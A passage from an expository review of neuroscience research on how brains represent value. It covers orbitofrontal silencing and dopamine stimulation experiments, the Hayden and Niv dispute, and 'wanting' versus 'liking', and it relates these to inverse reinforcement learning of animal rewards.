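Setogawa and colleagues temporarily silenced part of the OFC in two monkeys by injecting muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons, at sites where they had recorded value signals. The monkeys chose between offers of one, two or four drops that required one, two or four rounds of work. After the drug, they took the worse offer more often, but only when the two offers were close in value. They also took longer to choose. They still chose well when the offers differed more, so either the remaining OFC or some other region was enough for easy choices.

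Kuwabara and colleagues silenced the corresponding region in mice choosing between water and sugar water, using light to excite the inhibitory cells there. Choices became more variable in all seven mice, while the same light had no clear effect in three mice without the light-sensitive protein. With the region silenced, the mice relied more on simple habits such as favoring one side, repeating the last choice or switching from it. They also licked a little less, but the size of this drop did not predict how much their choices suffered.

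Some of the erratic variation in exchange rates under silencing could come from the way researchers calculate the rate, as exp(−a₀/a₁), where a₁ measures how sharply choices depend on the amounts. A mouse with a₀ = −1 and a₁ = 1.2 has a rate of 2.3. If noise lowers a₀ by 0.3, the rate rises to 3.0. A mouse that has almost stopped attending to the amounts, with a₀ = −0.25 and a₁ = 0.3, also has a rate of 2.3, but the same change in a₀ raises it to 6.3. An erratic exchange rate can therefore mean that a mouse is no longer choosing by value, rather than that it values the drinks differently.

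#### Rats that kept choosing normally

In rats, by contrast, silencing the lateral OFC did not disrupt choices between differently flavored food pellets (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2017, *Lateral orbitofrontal inactivation dissociates devaluation-sensitive behavior and economic choice*). The rats had clear exchange rates, from 1:1 to more than 8:1 depending on the rat and the flavors. Silencing did disrupt their behavior in a devaluation test, which measures whether an animal works less for a food that has lost its appeal. Silencing the medial OFC did not affect choices either (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2018, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*). In the same rats, it did disrupt work for rewards that required more and more effort, so the method was affecting the brain.

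Kuwabara and colleagues suspect that the silencing in the 2017 study was too weak. The rats had a protein that inhibits cells directly, which often works less well than exciting inhibitory cells. The rats also did the choice task before the devaluation test. Since the virus that delivers the protein takes time to work, the silencing may have been stronger by the devaluation test. If so, its success in that test does not show that it was effective during the choices.

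Gardner's group proposed instead that the OFC matters for new choices but not for practiced ones. In *Real-Time Value Integration during Economic Choice Is Regulated by Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Gardner, Conroy and colleagues, 2019), silencing the OFC did disrupt rats' choices just after a food's value changed. *Processing in Lateral Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required to Estimate Subjective Preference* (Gardner, Sanchez and colleagues, 2020) found that rats needed the lateral OFC when they first formed a preference between foods, but not once the preference was established. On this view, the OFC helps build or update a model of the options that other regions can then use.

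This explanation suits the monkey experiments fairly well, because the juices and amounts changed between sessions and the monkeys may have had to keep updating their preferences. It suits the mice less well, because silencing disrupted their choices even though they always chose between the same two drinks and had practiced the full task for at least five days. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) found that inhibiting the OFC while rats evaluated the options impaired their choices, as did inhibiting the dorsomedial striatum, so the disagreement isn't simply between rats and other animals. To separate the effect of practice from that of the strength of silencing, researchers would have to measure how completely the cells fall silent in the same animals, early and late in training.

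The rat results do not necessarily contradict the effects of electric current in monkeys. A brain might use OFC values when they are available but be able to choose without them, so a current could bias choices even though silencing had no effect. However, if an inferred exchange rate stayed the same during silencing, it would have to come from values stored or computed somewhere else as well.

### Dopamine stimulation as a teaching signal

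Applying electrical current to the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) changes the choice the animal is making at that moment. Researchers usually expect dopamine to change later choices, by acting as the prediction error the animal learns from.

In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this in rats using an effect called *blocking*. If a rat already knows that one cue predicts sugar water, and a second cue then appears alongside it with the same reward, the rat learns little about the second cue. The first cue already predicts the full reward of 1, so the prediction error that drives learning is 1 − 1 = 0. If stimulation adds 0.5 to the error and the learning rate is 0.2, the second cue should gain 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 in value on the first trial.

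Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats when the reward arrived. When the second cue later appeared alone, these rats went to the reward port more than rats that had received the light between trials. This difference fits a signal that teaches an animal about what has just happened. In other tests, the light also made rats lose interest in a cue more slowly when the expected reward got worse or failed to come.

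Stauffer and colleagues applied the method to monkeys in 2016. Some images predicted juice alone, and others predicted juice and light stimulation of dopamine neurons. The monkeys came to prefer the images that predicted stimulation, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to those images. This fits the view that dopamine responses, which match utility in monkeys' gambles, influence choice. But as with the exploring mice, neither experiment shows whether the light acted as a reward or as a prediction error.

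### Rewards that change choices without dopamine

Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, found that dopamine in one task looked like a prediction error but did not appear to cause the effect of reward on the next choice. They trained 18 mice on a version of the two-step task, in which a mouse first chose a left or right port. One choice made an upper port available 80 percent of the time and a lower port 20 percent of the time, and the other choice had the opposite odds. At any given time, either one of these two ports gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, or both gave a reward half the time. These reward odds changed without warning.

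The mice tended to repeat their first choice after a usual transition led to a reward, but to switch after an unusual transition did, as if aiming for the port that had just delivered the reward. Without a reward, the type of transition made little difference to what they did next.

Two models could explain this pattern equally well once the researchers allowed for the weaker influence of missing rewards. In one, the mouse learns a separate value for each port and plans accordingly. In the other, it uses past rewards to infer a *hidden state*, which it cannot see directly. Here the hidden state is which port is currently the good one.

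The models differ in what a reward at the upper port implies about the lower one. Suppose that the mouse considers only the two uneven sets of odds and starts out thinking them equally likely. After a reward at the upper port, Bayes' rule gives

P(upper port is good) = 0.5 × 0.8/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The chance of reward is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 at the upper port and 0.32 at the lower port. A mouse that learned about the ports separately would raise its estimate for the upper port but leave the lower one at 0.5.

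Blanco-Pozo and colleagues used photometry to look for this difference in dopamine activity in the midbrain and two parts of the striatum. The dopamine response on reaching a port was smaller if the other port had been rewarded on the previous trial. This supports the hidden-state model, and it is another case in which researchers could distinguish between models using recordings but not behavior.

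The signal in the nucleus accumbens also followed the formula for prediction error. The higher a port's inferred value, the larger the response when the port became available and the smaller the response when the outcome arrived. Dopamine activity also varied with recent reward rate and with movements to one side, so it was not a pure prediction error.

#### Stimulation at the choice and at the outcome

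In a new group of seven mice, the researchers activated dopamine neurons with five brief pulses of light on a quarter of trials. Outside the task, these mice poked their noses into a port to get the same stimulation more often than a control group of five mice did, so the stimulation was strong enough to reinforce an action. Stimulation just after the first choice made a mouse more likely to repeat that choice on the next trial (p = 0.008).

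Light stimulation at the outcome had no significant effect on the next choice, although natural dopamine responses were largest at that time. If stimulation had acted like a reward, it should have made the mice more likely to repeat their choice after a common transition and to switch after a rare one. The data were about 21 times more probable if stimulation had no effect on choice than if it acted like a reward. Stimulation did make the mice start the next trial sooner.

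In seven other mice, inhibiting dopamine neurons at the outcome also did not weaken the effect of reward in the two-step task. The data favored no effect by about 16 to 1, although in a separate task the inhibition made mice less likely to repeat the action they had just taken. Greenstreet and colleagues had earlier found that stimulation at the outcome did not bias later choices in their sound task.

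Blanco-Pozo and colleagues explain the results with a simulation of two networks. One models the frontal cortex and learns to predict what the mouse will observe next, and so comes to track which port is good. The other models the basal ganglia (deep structures that include the striatum) and uses prediction errors to learn which action to take given the first network's activity. After training, the researchers fixed all the connections. The simulated mouse still adjusted its choices from trial to trial, because each outcome changed the activity of the first network.

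On this account, a reward affects the next choice because it is evidence about the hidden state. Water at the upper port suggests that the upper port is good, and the mouse has already learned what to do in that case. Stimulating the midbrain with light provides no such evidence. It strengthens the action the mouse has just taken. At the outcome, that action is a poke into the only available port, and strengthening it doesn't affect whether the mouse goes left or right next time. When the researchers simulated stimulation as a positive prediction error, it encouraged the mouse to repeat its first choice if it came after that choice and had no effect if it came at the outcome, as in the real mice.

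The dopamine recordings matched values that researchers had inferred from the mice's choices, including the effect of a reward at one port on the value of the other. Yet changing the dopamine signal at the outcome did not change the choices that followed, so such a match does not show that dopamine drives those choices. Dopamine may have helped the mice learn the task over weeks of training without causing the trial-by-trial adjustments to which the researchers fitted their model.

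The hidden state also matters for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). If the model's states include only which ports are lit, a mouse that goes left in one block and right in the next seems to have changed what it finds rewarding. If the states also include the mouse's belief about which port is good, a constant reward for water explains both choices. Dopamine recordings could help show that the model with beliefs is better, but the effect of stimulating dopamine neurons at the outcome would be a poor measure of how rewarding the water is.

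The mice in this experiment were highly trained, and their task had a simple hidden structure. Steinberg's rats and Stauffer's monkeys were learning about new cues, so stimulation could change their behavior by changing what they learned. Animals may rely on dopamine more directly when they have not yet discovered a task's hidden state or when the task has none.

### What stimulation adds to the brain's activity

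Stimulation rarely changes only one signal. In the OFC, current reaches offer value cells for both juices, cells that represent the choice, and cells with no known role in it. Range adaptation still provides unusually good evidence that offer value cells cause the bias, because only they should produce a bias that varies with the two ranges. The variability caused by very weak current is harder to attribute to a particular group of cells.

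Light can stimulate dopamine neurons alone, but it makes them fire together in a way that may never happen naturally. If each neuron has its own reward prediction, as in distributional coding, a medium-sized reward should increase the firing of some neurons and decrease that of others. Light that excites them all would resemble a reward larger than every neuron's prediction. Markowitz and colleagues matched their light pulses to the size of natural dopamine peaks, but a pulse that produces the right total size can still produce the wrong pattern across cells. An unnatural pattern could also explain why stimulation fails to change choices, but Blanco-Pozo and colleagues found that inhibition had no effect either.

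Stimulation may also lead an animal to repeat an action without making the result more valuable. When mice repeat a choice that came with dopamine stimulation, they may expect something better from it, or the stimulation may have made the movement itself more habitual, as Greenstreet and colleagues propose for the tail of the striatum. An IRL model fitted to the choices could assign a higher reward to the action in either case. Habit is a much less likely explanation for the effect of 50 µA in the OFC, because the current changed the choice on the same trial and the researchers randomly mixed trials with and without it.

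An experimenter could separate the two explanations for dopamine by pairing stimulation with a cue that moves from side to side, then measuring how much juice the animal will give up for the stimulation. If the animal values the outcome, it should follow the cue and give up about the same amount of juice on either side. If stimulation has only strengthened a movement, the animal should keep going to the old side when the cue moves.

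## The dispute over whether value exists in the brain

The stimulation experiments complete an argument that the brain computes the values researchers infer from choices. It has four premises:

1. Assigning a subjective value to each option predicts an animal's choices.
2. The firing of some neurons rises or falls with those values.
3. Nothing else explains the match.
4. Changing the activity of those neurons changes the choices.

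One position is that the brain computes values and uses them to choose. In the BJKS Podcast episode *89. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa*, Padoa-Schioppa says it is undisputed that the brain computes and represents values.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, dispute that value exists in the brain. By value they mean a single number for each option, on a scale common to all goods, that does not depend on what other options are available. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it has to, but doubt that it normally makes choices by computing them.

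### Choosers that compute no values

A good fit between choices and values is weak evidence by itself, because an agent that never computes values can produce one. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated such an agent. It stores one number, W, and takes the first of two actions with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−W)). After each choice it changes W:

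W ← W + α(2R − 1)(a − P)

Here R is 1 if a reward came and 0 if not, a is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and α is the learning rate. Suppose α is 0.17 and W is 0, which makes P 0.5. If the agent takes the first action and gets a reward, W rises by 0.17 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.085 and P rises to 0.52. If no reward comes, W falls by the same amount. The agent learns to prefer the better action without estimating the value of either. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein could still fit a standard value-learning model to its choices and extract a value for each action.

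Hayden and Niv propose that animals often learn in this way, which is called *direct policy learning*. In their example, four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A policy learner may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, which don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third. They also cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015), in which people learned about one pair of options that won money and another pair that lost it. When later offered the worse winning option and the better losing one, people tended to choose the losing one. A policy learner would do this because it had learned to avoid the first and favor the second. But a learner that values each option relative to its pair would do it too, which is how Palminteri and colleagues explained their result.

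People can also choose by rules that need no common scale. Someone looking for an apartment may compare rents, take the cheaper one if the difference is large, and otherwise compare neighborhoods. Hayden and Niv point out that this kind of rule reproduces many oddities in choices between gambles, including some intransitive choices. A utility curve that fits choices in one situation also often fails in another. In the St. Petersburg game, a prize starts at 1 dollar and doubles with every coin toss until the coin lands heads. Each possible prize adds 50 cents to the expected payout, which is therefore infinite, yet people won't pay even 10 dollars to play. A utility curve that flattens for large sums can explain this, but it has to flatten so fast that it predicts other choices wrongly.

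On the BJKS Podcast, Padoa-Schioppa grants that habits and many everyday decisions may not involve computing values. He rejects the claim that choice never requires it, but Hayden and Niv don't make that claim. They disagree mainly about how common valuation is, and so about whether an experimenter can assume it in a given task. Valuation is more plausible for juices than for most gambles because, as Padoa-Schioppa pointed out earlier, different flavors share no scale on which to compare them.

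Perkins and Rich tested this for options with two separate attributes. Their monkeys chose between drinks that differed in sweetness and in the chance of delivery, with a bar showing each attribute. The bar's color determined whether taller meant better or worse. When one drink was better in both respects, the monkeys made more mistakes if the two sweetness bars followed opposite rules and the two probability bars did too. They did not make more mistakes when the two bars within an option followed opposite rules. This suggests that the monkeys compared sweetness with sweetness and probability with probability, although a weighted sum of the two attributes predicted their choices well.

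At any moment, about 10 percent of the 322 OFC neurons tracked both attributes of the chosen drink, and 20 to 30 percent tracked a single attribute. Almost none tracked both attributes of the rejected drink, although comparing whole values would require such neurons.

### Neurons that only seem to follow value

Many studies have reported that 10 to 40 percent of neurons in the striatum track an *action value*, the reward an animal expects from one particular action. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two actions whose chances of reward change every few dozen trials. Researchers estimate the value of each action from past choices and rewards, then test whether a neuron's spike count varies with one of the two values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein showed that neurons unrelated to the task often pass this test.

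The estimated value changes slowly because the animal learns slowly. A neuron's firing rate also changes slowly, for reasons such as tiredness or a shifting electrode. The table shows a made-up example in which both happen to rise.

| Trials | Estimated value of the action | Average spikes per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| 21–40 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| 41–60 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 61–80 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
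| 81–100 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

If the spike counts are about as noisy as random (Poisson) counts, a regression on the 100 trials gives a t-value of about 2.2, which passes the usual threshold of 2. But the test treats each trial as separate evidence, when there are only two slow trends, and two unrelated trends will often run in the same or opposite directions. More trials make the problem worse, since with 80 trials in each row instead of 20, the same two trends would give a t-value of 4.3.

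Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein ran the standard test on simulated neurons and on real recordings, using action values from a simulated learner in both cases. About 10 percent of unrelated neurons should pass by chance, because the test covers two action values, each at a 5 percent threshold.

| Neurons | Related to the values? | Classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, following one action value | Yes | 42% |
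| Simulated, drifting at random | No | 42% |
| Monkey motor cortex | No | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anesthetized rats | No | 23% |
| Rat basal ganglia, recorded during another experiment | No | 43% |

One proposed test compares each neuron's activity with the action values from its own session and from many other sessions. A real action-value neuron should match its own session better than most others. In 214 neurons from an earlier study of rat basal ganglia, this test reduced the share classified as action-value neurons from 32 percent to 3.6 percent, where chance would give about 2 percent. However, the test found only 29 percent of simulated action-value neurons, compared with 42 percent for the standard method.

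A neuron can also follow the animal's *policy*, the probability that it will take a given action, and look as if it follows an action value. Policy depends on the difference between the two values, so it correlates with both, but in noisy data often only one of the correlations is significant. In simulations of the agent that learns W, 38 percent of neurons that followed its policy passed as action-value neurons, although the agent had no action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein suggest mixing four sets of reward probabilities at random, each with its own cue:

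| Chance of reward, left and right | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The sum and the difference are uncorrelated across these sets. A policy neuron's activity should track only the difference, while the activity of a neuron that represents the value of going left should track both. Because the sets change at random from trial to trial, slow drift cannot produce either pattern. In simulations, 32 percent of action-value neurons passed both tests, compared with 5 percent of policy neurons and 0.2 percent of drifting neurons.

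The main reply came from a group whose earlier findings were in question. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed recordings from 27 rats that chose between two arms of a maze for water. Two of their tests compared each neuron's activity with values from other sessions or from simulated ones. The other two scrambled the timing of each neuron's slow fluctuations while preserving their size. Action-value signals remained in most areas, including parts of the striatum, but not in the dorsolateral striatum.

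Shin and colleagues also argue that comparing sessions can be too strict a test. In their task the better arm switched sides after every block of about 40 trials, so the values in any two sessions tended to rise and fall together or in opposition. A real action-value neuron would therefore also match the values from many of the wrong sessions. This is a fair defense of the correlations, but the reanalysis gives less support to the idea of separate cells for each action. In every brain area, at most 23 percent of the action-value neurons followed an action value without also following the sum or the difference of the two action values.

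Researchers now often guard against drift. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025) uses simulated sessions to test for "nonsense correlations", and *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (2026) compares real sessions instead. The problem hardly affects the juice experiments, because the offers changed unpredictably from trial to trial. It is more serious for any inferred reward that changes smoothly over time, as in the driving study.

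### Salience, vigor, attention and identity

A neural signal can correlate with value even if the brain does not compute value. Hayden and Niv compare the brain to a swarm of bees choosing a nest site. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter, but each scout checks only three or four of them, and the swarm settles on a site as scouts recruit one another. A scout's signal correlates weakly with a site's overall value, although no bee has calculated that value.

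Researchers can sometimes separate value from salience and from the vigor of an animal's movements, which usually rise along with it. In 2004 Matthew Roesch and Carl Olson promised monkeys a large or small reward while threatening them with a large or small penalty. A larger penalty lowers the value of the situation but increases motivation. Activity in the OFC tracked value, while activity in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, tracked motivation. Attention is harder to separate from value. Perkins and Rich note that OFC neurons represent the value of a cue more strongly when a monkey attends to it, so attention seems at least partly to amplify a value signal rather than produce activity that only resembles one.

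Hayden and Niv also suggest that OFC neurons may represent *which* option is present. Suppose a neuron responds differently to each of three options, in an order unrelated to their value. In two of the six possible orders, the response rises or falls steadily with value, so a third of such neurons would look like value neurons. This would explain why some OFC neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and many do neither.

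The evidence from satiety counts against this as a full explanation. In the experiment described earlier, from *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex* (Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz, 2021), responses to bundles of juice changed as monkeys tired of one of the juices, even though the bundles stayed the same. *Bridging across functional models* (Pessiglione and Daunizeau, 2021) shows that the mixture of rising and falling responses is also compatible with neurons encoding value. If one neuron fires at a rate of 10 + V and another at 10 − V, their total never changes, but a cell that subtracts the second from the first receives 2V. In the paper's simulated network, which combines the features of an object into a value, between 50 and 66 percent of neurons fired more as value rose, compared with 54 percent in recordings from monkeys.

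Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If neurons represent value on a common scale, they should respond the same way to a new pair of cues that each promise 0.1 ml of juice as to a single cue that promises 0.2 ml. The cues differ but the total amount of juice is the same, so the prediction holds even if the utility curve is not straight. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of no one who had tried this test.

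The stimulation results are harder than the correlations to explain by identity or attention. Ballesta and colleagues predicted that current would bias choices toward the juice with the wider range of values, and it did. If the cells signaled only which juice was present, there would be no reason to expect extra spikes to have this effect. Hayden and Niv's article does not discuss the result because it appeared at about the same time as the stimulation study.

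### Absolute or relative value

Hayden and Niv use "value" to mean something an option has regardless of what else is available. In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz found OFC neurons that responded weakly to reward B when the alternative was a better reward, A, and strongly when the alternative was a worse one, C. Hayden and Niv think the simplest interpretation is that these neurons represent preference. If so, the brain has already compared the rewards by the time the neurons fire, and the values it used must come from somewhere else.

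Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's finding of menu invariance supports the opposite conclusion, since the cells they recorded responded to a juice in the same way whatever the alternative. The two results may be compatible, because Tremblay and Schultz presented each pair of rewards in a long block, which gave neurons time to adapt to the range of values, while Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed the pairs from trial to trial. Hayden and Niv consider range adaptation a less parsimonious explanation. But monkeys' preferences did not change with the range in *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions*, so some part of the circuit seems to represent values that don't depend on the range.

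Both kinds of signal may coexist. In *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* (2023), people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains reported how much they valued different snacks. Activity at some sites in the OFC followed the value of the current snack, while activity at others depended on the values of snacks offered earlier.

Padoa-Schioppa objects that Hayden and Niv never explain how a preference signal would differ from a value signal. A signal that only ranked two options would be the same whether the first was slightly or much better. Chosen value cells in the juice task respond in proportion to value, so they carry more than a ranking, but a signal for the strength of a preference could also be graded.

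### No measure of value apart from preference

Hayden and Niv's deepest objection is that the circularity between choice and value also affects neural evidence, and even perfect recordings would not remove it. To show that some neurons represent value rather than preference, a researcher would have to find a case where the two differ and check which one the neurons' activity matches. But if preference is the only measure of value, nobody can identify such a case. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem".

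Hayden and Niv describe cases where preference seems to change while value should not. For example, training people to respond to a picture of a snack can make them choose that snack more often, though the snack is the same. Brain areas associated with value, including the OFC, change their activity along with the choices. They think this suggests that the activity reflects preference rather than value. A defender of value can answer that the training made people value the snack more, which shows how hard the problem is to avoid.

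Shi and colleagues answer by trusting the neurons once they have agreed with choices in ordinary conditions. They found that the monkeys were biased toward the second juice but their offer value cells were not, which is the kind of divergence between neurons and preference that Hayden and Niv ask for. This does not fully meet the objection, because a juice's flavor and amount were also the same in either position, so a cell that represented only flavor and amount would show no order bias either. The case for value therefore also depends on the evidence that the same kinds of cells follow individual exchange rates, which flavor and amount do not determine.

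### A map of the task

Other researchers accept that OFC neurons carry information about value but deny that this is the region's main function. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?*, Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) argue that the OFC represents the structure of a task, meaning which situation the animal is in and what is likely to follow. The brain can then work out values from this representation.

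In *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, Barack (2025) illustrates such a map with a pedestrian at a crossing. Stepping out leads to the far side with a probability of 0.6 and to the hospital with a probability of 0.4. If the far side is worth 1 and the hospital −10, stepping out is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4. When the light changes and the danger almost disappears, the same calculation gives nearly 1. A pedestrian who had stored only the value of stepping out would have to learn the new value from experience.

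Several experiments found signs of a map where value could not explain the results. In one described by Zhou and colleagues, rats smelled odors in two alternating sequences that offered the same rewards at each position. OFC neurons distinguished the sequences even at positions where both the odor and the reward were the same. In another, rats learned that one neutral cue came before another, before either was linked to food. Silencing the OFC during this stage prevented the rats from later inferring that the first cue predicted food. The map account fits the rats studied by Gardner and colleagues, which did not need the OFC for practiced choices, better than the mice studied by Kuwabara and colleagues, which did.

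Barack describes problems for both theories. Monkeys with OFC damage can still learn which objects bring rewards, which is surprising if the region stores values. The map theory doesn't easily explain why monkeys with extensive OFC damage can keep track of an unmarked strategy over several trials. Zhou and colleagues object that value signals appear all over the brain, but so do signals of task structure, for example in the hippocampus.

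Barack argues that each side emphasizes different findings because it starts from a different idea of what the OFC computes. When learning experiments seemed to contradict the value theory, Padoa-Schioppa replied that the values used in choice and those used in learning are in principle unrelated. The distinction is reasonable, but it could be used to dismiss any learning result that contradicts the theory. Testing it requires measuring both kinds of value in the same animals. Miller and colleagues did this in rats and found that the OFC values served learning.

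Even if the map theory is right, the brain may still compute value. Pessiglione and Daunizeau's network shows how one region could contain both a map and a value signal, with some neurons representing features of the situation and others combining them into a value. Damaging the simulated network produced intransitive choices, as OFC damage does in people. The risk in checking an inferred reward is that a region can contain enough information to predict value without computing it. A decoder trained on a map of the task could itself learn which positions lead to food and so reproduce the inferred reward.

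### Economists and philosophers on neural utility

Some economists think the dispute has no bearing on their subject. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that a utility function is only a compact way of saying that a person's choices are consistent. In their view, economic theory makes no claims about the brain, so a brain without utilities would not refute it. Hayden and Niv recall Milton Friedman's older comparison with a billiards player who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry.

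Colin Camerer, a behavioral economist, replied that economists had once treated companies as black boxes too, and had learned much by looking inside. He argued that knowing how people choose could suggest new influences on choice and help predict what people will do in unfamiliar conditions. The bricked-up corridor in the first section supports his argument about prediction, because two rewards that fit all past behavior predicted different behavior once the corridor was blocked. Gul and Pesendorfer are right that neural data cannot contradict a theory that makes no claims about the brain. But by the same reasoning, such a theory's good fit to choices does not show what people find rewarding.

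Philosophers have asked what it would mean to find utility in the brain. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions*, endorses Roberto Fumagalli's argument that neural utility has added to the confusion over what utility means. Economists already distinguished decision utility, the weight an outcome has in choice, from experienced utility, how good it feels. A neural measure adds a third quantity that can differ from both. In Hollon's rats, for example, one lever evoked more dopamine release, but the rats preferred the other. The recordings do not show whether dopamine release or choice reflects the rats' true utility.

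Petracca criticizes the claim that the brain assigns value to goods, such as a peach, rather than to actions, such as reaching for the peach. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad concluded from their first recordings that "economic choice is essentially choice between goods rather than choice between actions". Petracca objects that this turns a finding about one kind of task into a definition. If a choice depends on the actions it requires, a defender can say that it was not really an economic choice, so it cannot count as evidence against the theory. The definition would also exclude much of what economists study.

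Outside the laboratory, goods rarely appear side by side on a screen. A diner choosing wine may pick up the bottles, read the labels and ask for a taste, so acting is part of deciding. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai varied the eye movement needed to obtain each juice and found that monkeys still seemed to choose between juices rather than between eye movements, but they acknowledged that choices and actions are seldom so easy to separate in real life. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* (2026) has the same limitation because it starts from the values of goods and leaves out their locations.

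The limit matters for rewards inferred from natural behavior. The mice in the empty arena were choosing movements, with no juice or other good to separate from those movements. Evidence that a monkey's OFC represents the values of juices gives little reason to expect the OFC, or any other region, to represent the reward an IRL program assigns to rearing after grooming.

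## Wanting, liking and whether dopamine tracks welfare

Even if neuroscientists agreed that the brain computes value, they would not know whether people are better off when they get what they value most. An outcome's decision utility, or its weight in a choice, can differ from its experienced utility, or how good it feels. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One shocks him every time he uses it, but he forgets by the next morning, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

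Kahneman and colleagues also define *predicted utility*, how good someone believes an outcome will feel, and *remembered utility*, how good or bad it seems afterwards. In one of their experiments, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to 15°C. When they had to choose one trial to repeat, 69 percent chose the longer one.

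The proposed explanation is that people remember an episode by averaging its worst moment and its last moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted. In the 21 people whose pain clearly eased, the average pain rating fell from 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at 90 seconds, on a scale from 0 to 14. If the pain was worst at 60 seconds, the average of peak and end is 8.5 for the short trial and 6.45 for the long one, even though the long trial contains all the pain of the short one plus another half minute of it. An IRL program fitted to these choices would infer that the extra half minute is rewarding.

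### "Wanting" and "liking"

*What is the role of dopamine in reward* (Berridge and Robinson, 1998) draws a similar distinction for animals, which can't rate their pleasure. "Wanting", or *incentive salience*, is the pull of a reward, or of a cue for it, that makes an animal approach it and work for it. "Liking" is the animal's immediate reaction of pleasure when the reward arrives. The quotation marks signal that neither has to be conscious. Most laboratory measures of reward, such as choice, food intake and lever pressing, capture "wanting", and researchers then assume that animals "like" a reward as much as they "want" it.

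| Kind of utility | How researchers measure it | Closest counterpart in animals |
|---|---|---|
| Decision utility | Choices, or work done for a reward | "Wanting" |
| Experienced utility | Ratings at the time, or facial reactions | "Liking" |
| Predicted utility | What people say they expect to feel | Learned expectation of reward |

The first row is only approximate, because Berridge and Aldridge treat incentive salience as one form of decision utility, the form behind cue-triggered cravings. A dental appointment, for example, can have decision utility without incentive salience, since someone can choose to book one without feeling drawn to it.

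### Reading "liking" from a rat's face

To measure "liking", researchers squirt a solution into a rat's mouth through an implanted tube, so that the rat doesn't have to choose or approach anything. They film its face and score the video in slow motion. Rats respond to sugar by sticking out their tongues and licking their paws, and to bitter quinine by gaping, shaking their heads and flailing their forelimbs. Human newborns, apes and monkeys also make distinct faces for sweet and bitter tastes.

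The method assumes that these movements express how good the taste is to the rat. They could instead be reflexes, since even rats whose forebrain has been disconnected still produce them. But intact rats can reverse their reaction to a taste. They start to gape at a sweet taste after it has been followed by an injection that causes nausea, whereas rats with a disconnected forebrain don't. The nausea could also change the taste itself, but this is less likely because people who develop such an aversion say that the food tastes as sweet as before but has become unpleasant.

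A third objection is that the reactions only show whether the rat is willing to swallow. Berridge and Robinson respond by citing rats with amygdala damage that no longer drank salt water when their bodies lacked salt, but still reacted to its taste with the usual signs of pleasure. The method does not establish whether a rat consciously enjoys anything. The claim that tongue movements indicate pleasure is thus a linking hypothesis too, supported mainly by evidence that hunger, salt deprivation and illness change rats' reactions and people's ratings in the same direction. The method also works only for tastes, so it can't show whether a mouse in an empty arena enjoys rearing.

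### Removing dopamine and adding it

Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine neurons and ten control rats with a harmless solution. They analyzed the 12 poisoned rats that refused all food throughout the tests and had to be fed by stomach tube. Those rats had lost an average of 90 percent of the dopamine in the dorsal striatum and 74 percent in the nucleus accumbens. They still showed as many signs of "liking" sugar as the control rats did, showed more of them when the solution was stronger, and gaped at bitter quinine. After a new sweet taste was followed by nausea three times, they gaped at that taste too, so they could still learn to dislike something.

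Only three of the 12 rats had lost more than 99 percent of the dopamine in both regions, and a moderate loss of pleasure could easily go unnoticed in so few animals. Eight rats that had lost more than 98 percent in the dorsal striatum provide less dramatic but more reliable evidence. They showed slightly more positive reactions to sugar than the controls (5.9 against 3.3 on average). Drugs that block dopamine receptors also make rats eat less and work less for food without making them react to tastes with more disgust. A reward inferred from what the poisoned rats did would put the value of sugar at zero, even though their faces suggest that they enjoyed it.

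Raising dopamine increases effort. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a mutation that leaves 70 percent more dopamine between their neurons. In a runway leading to a sweet reward, they left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less and were harder to distract. But they showed no more signs of "liking" when they tasted sugar. The mutants also learned the task in fewer trials, so part of their advantage may come from learning rather than from "wanting". An IRL model fitted to their running would still assign sugar a higher reward value for them than for other mice, with no evidence that it tastes any better to them.

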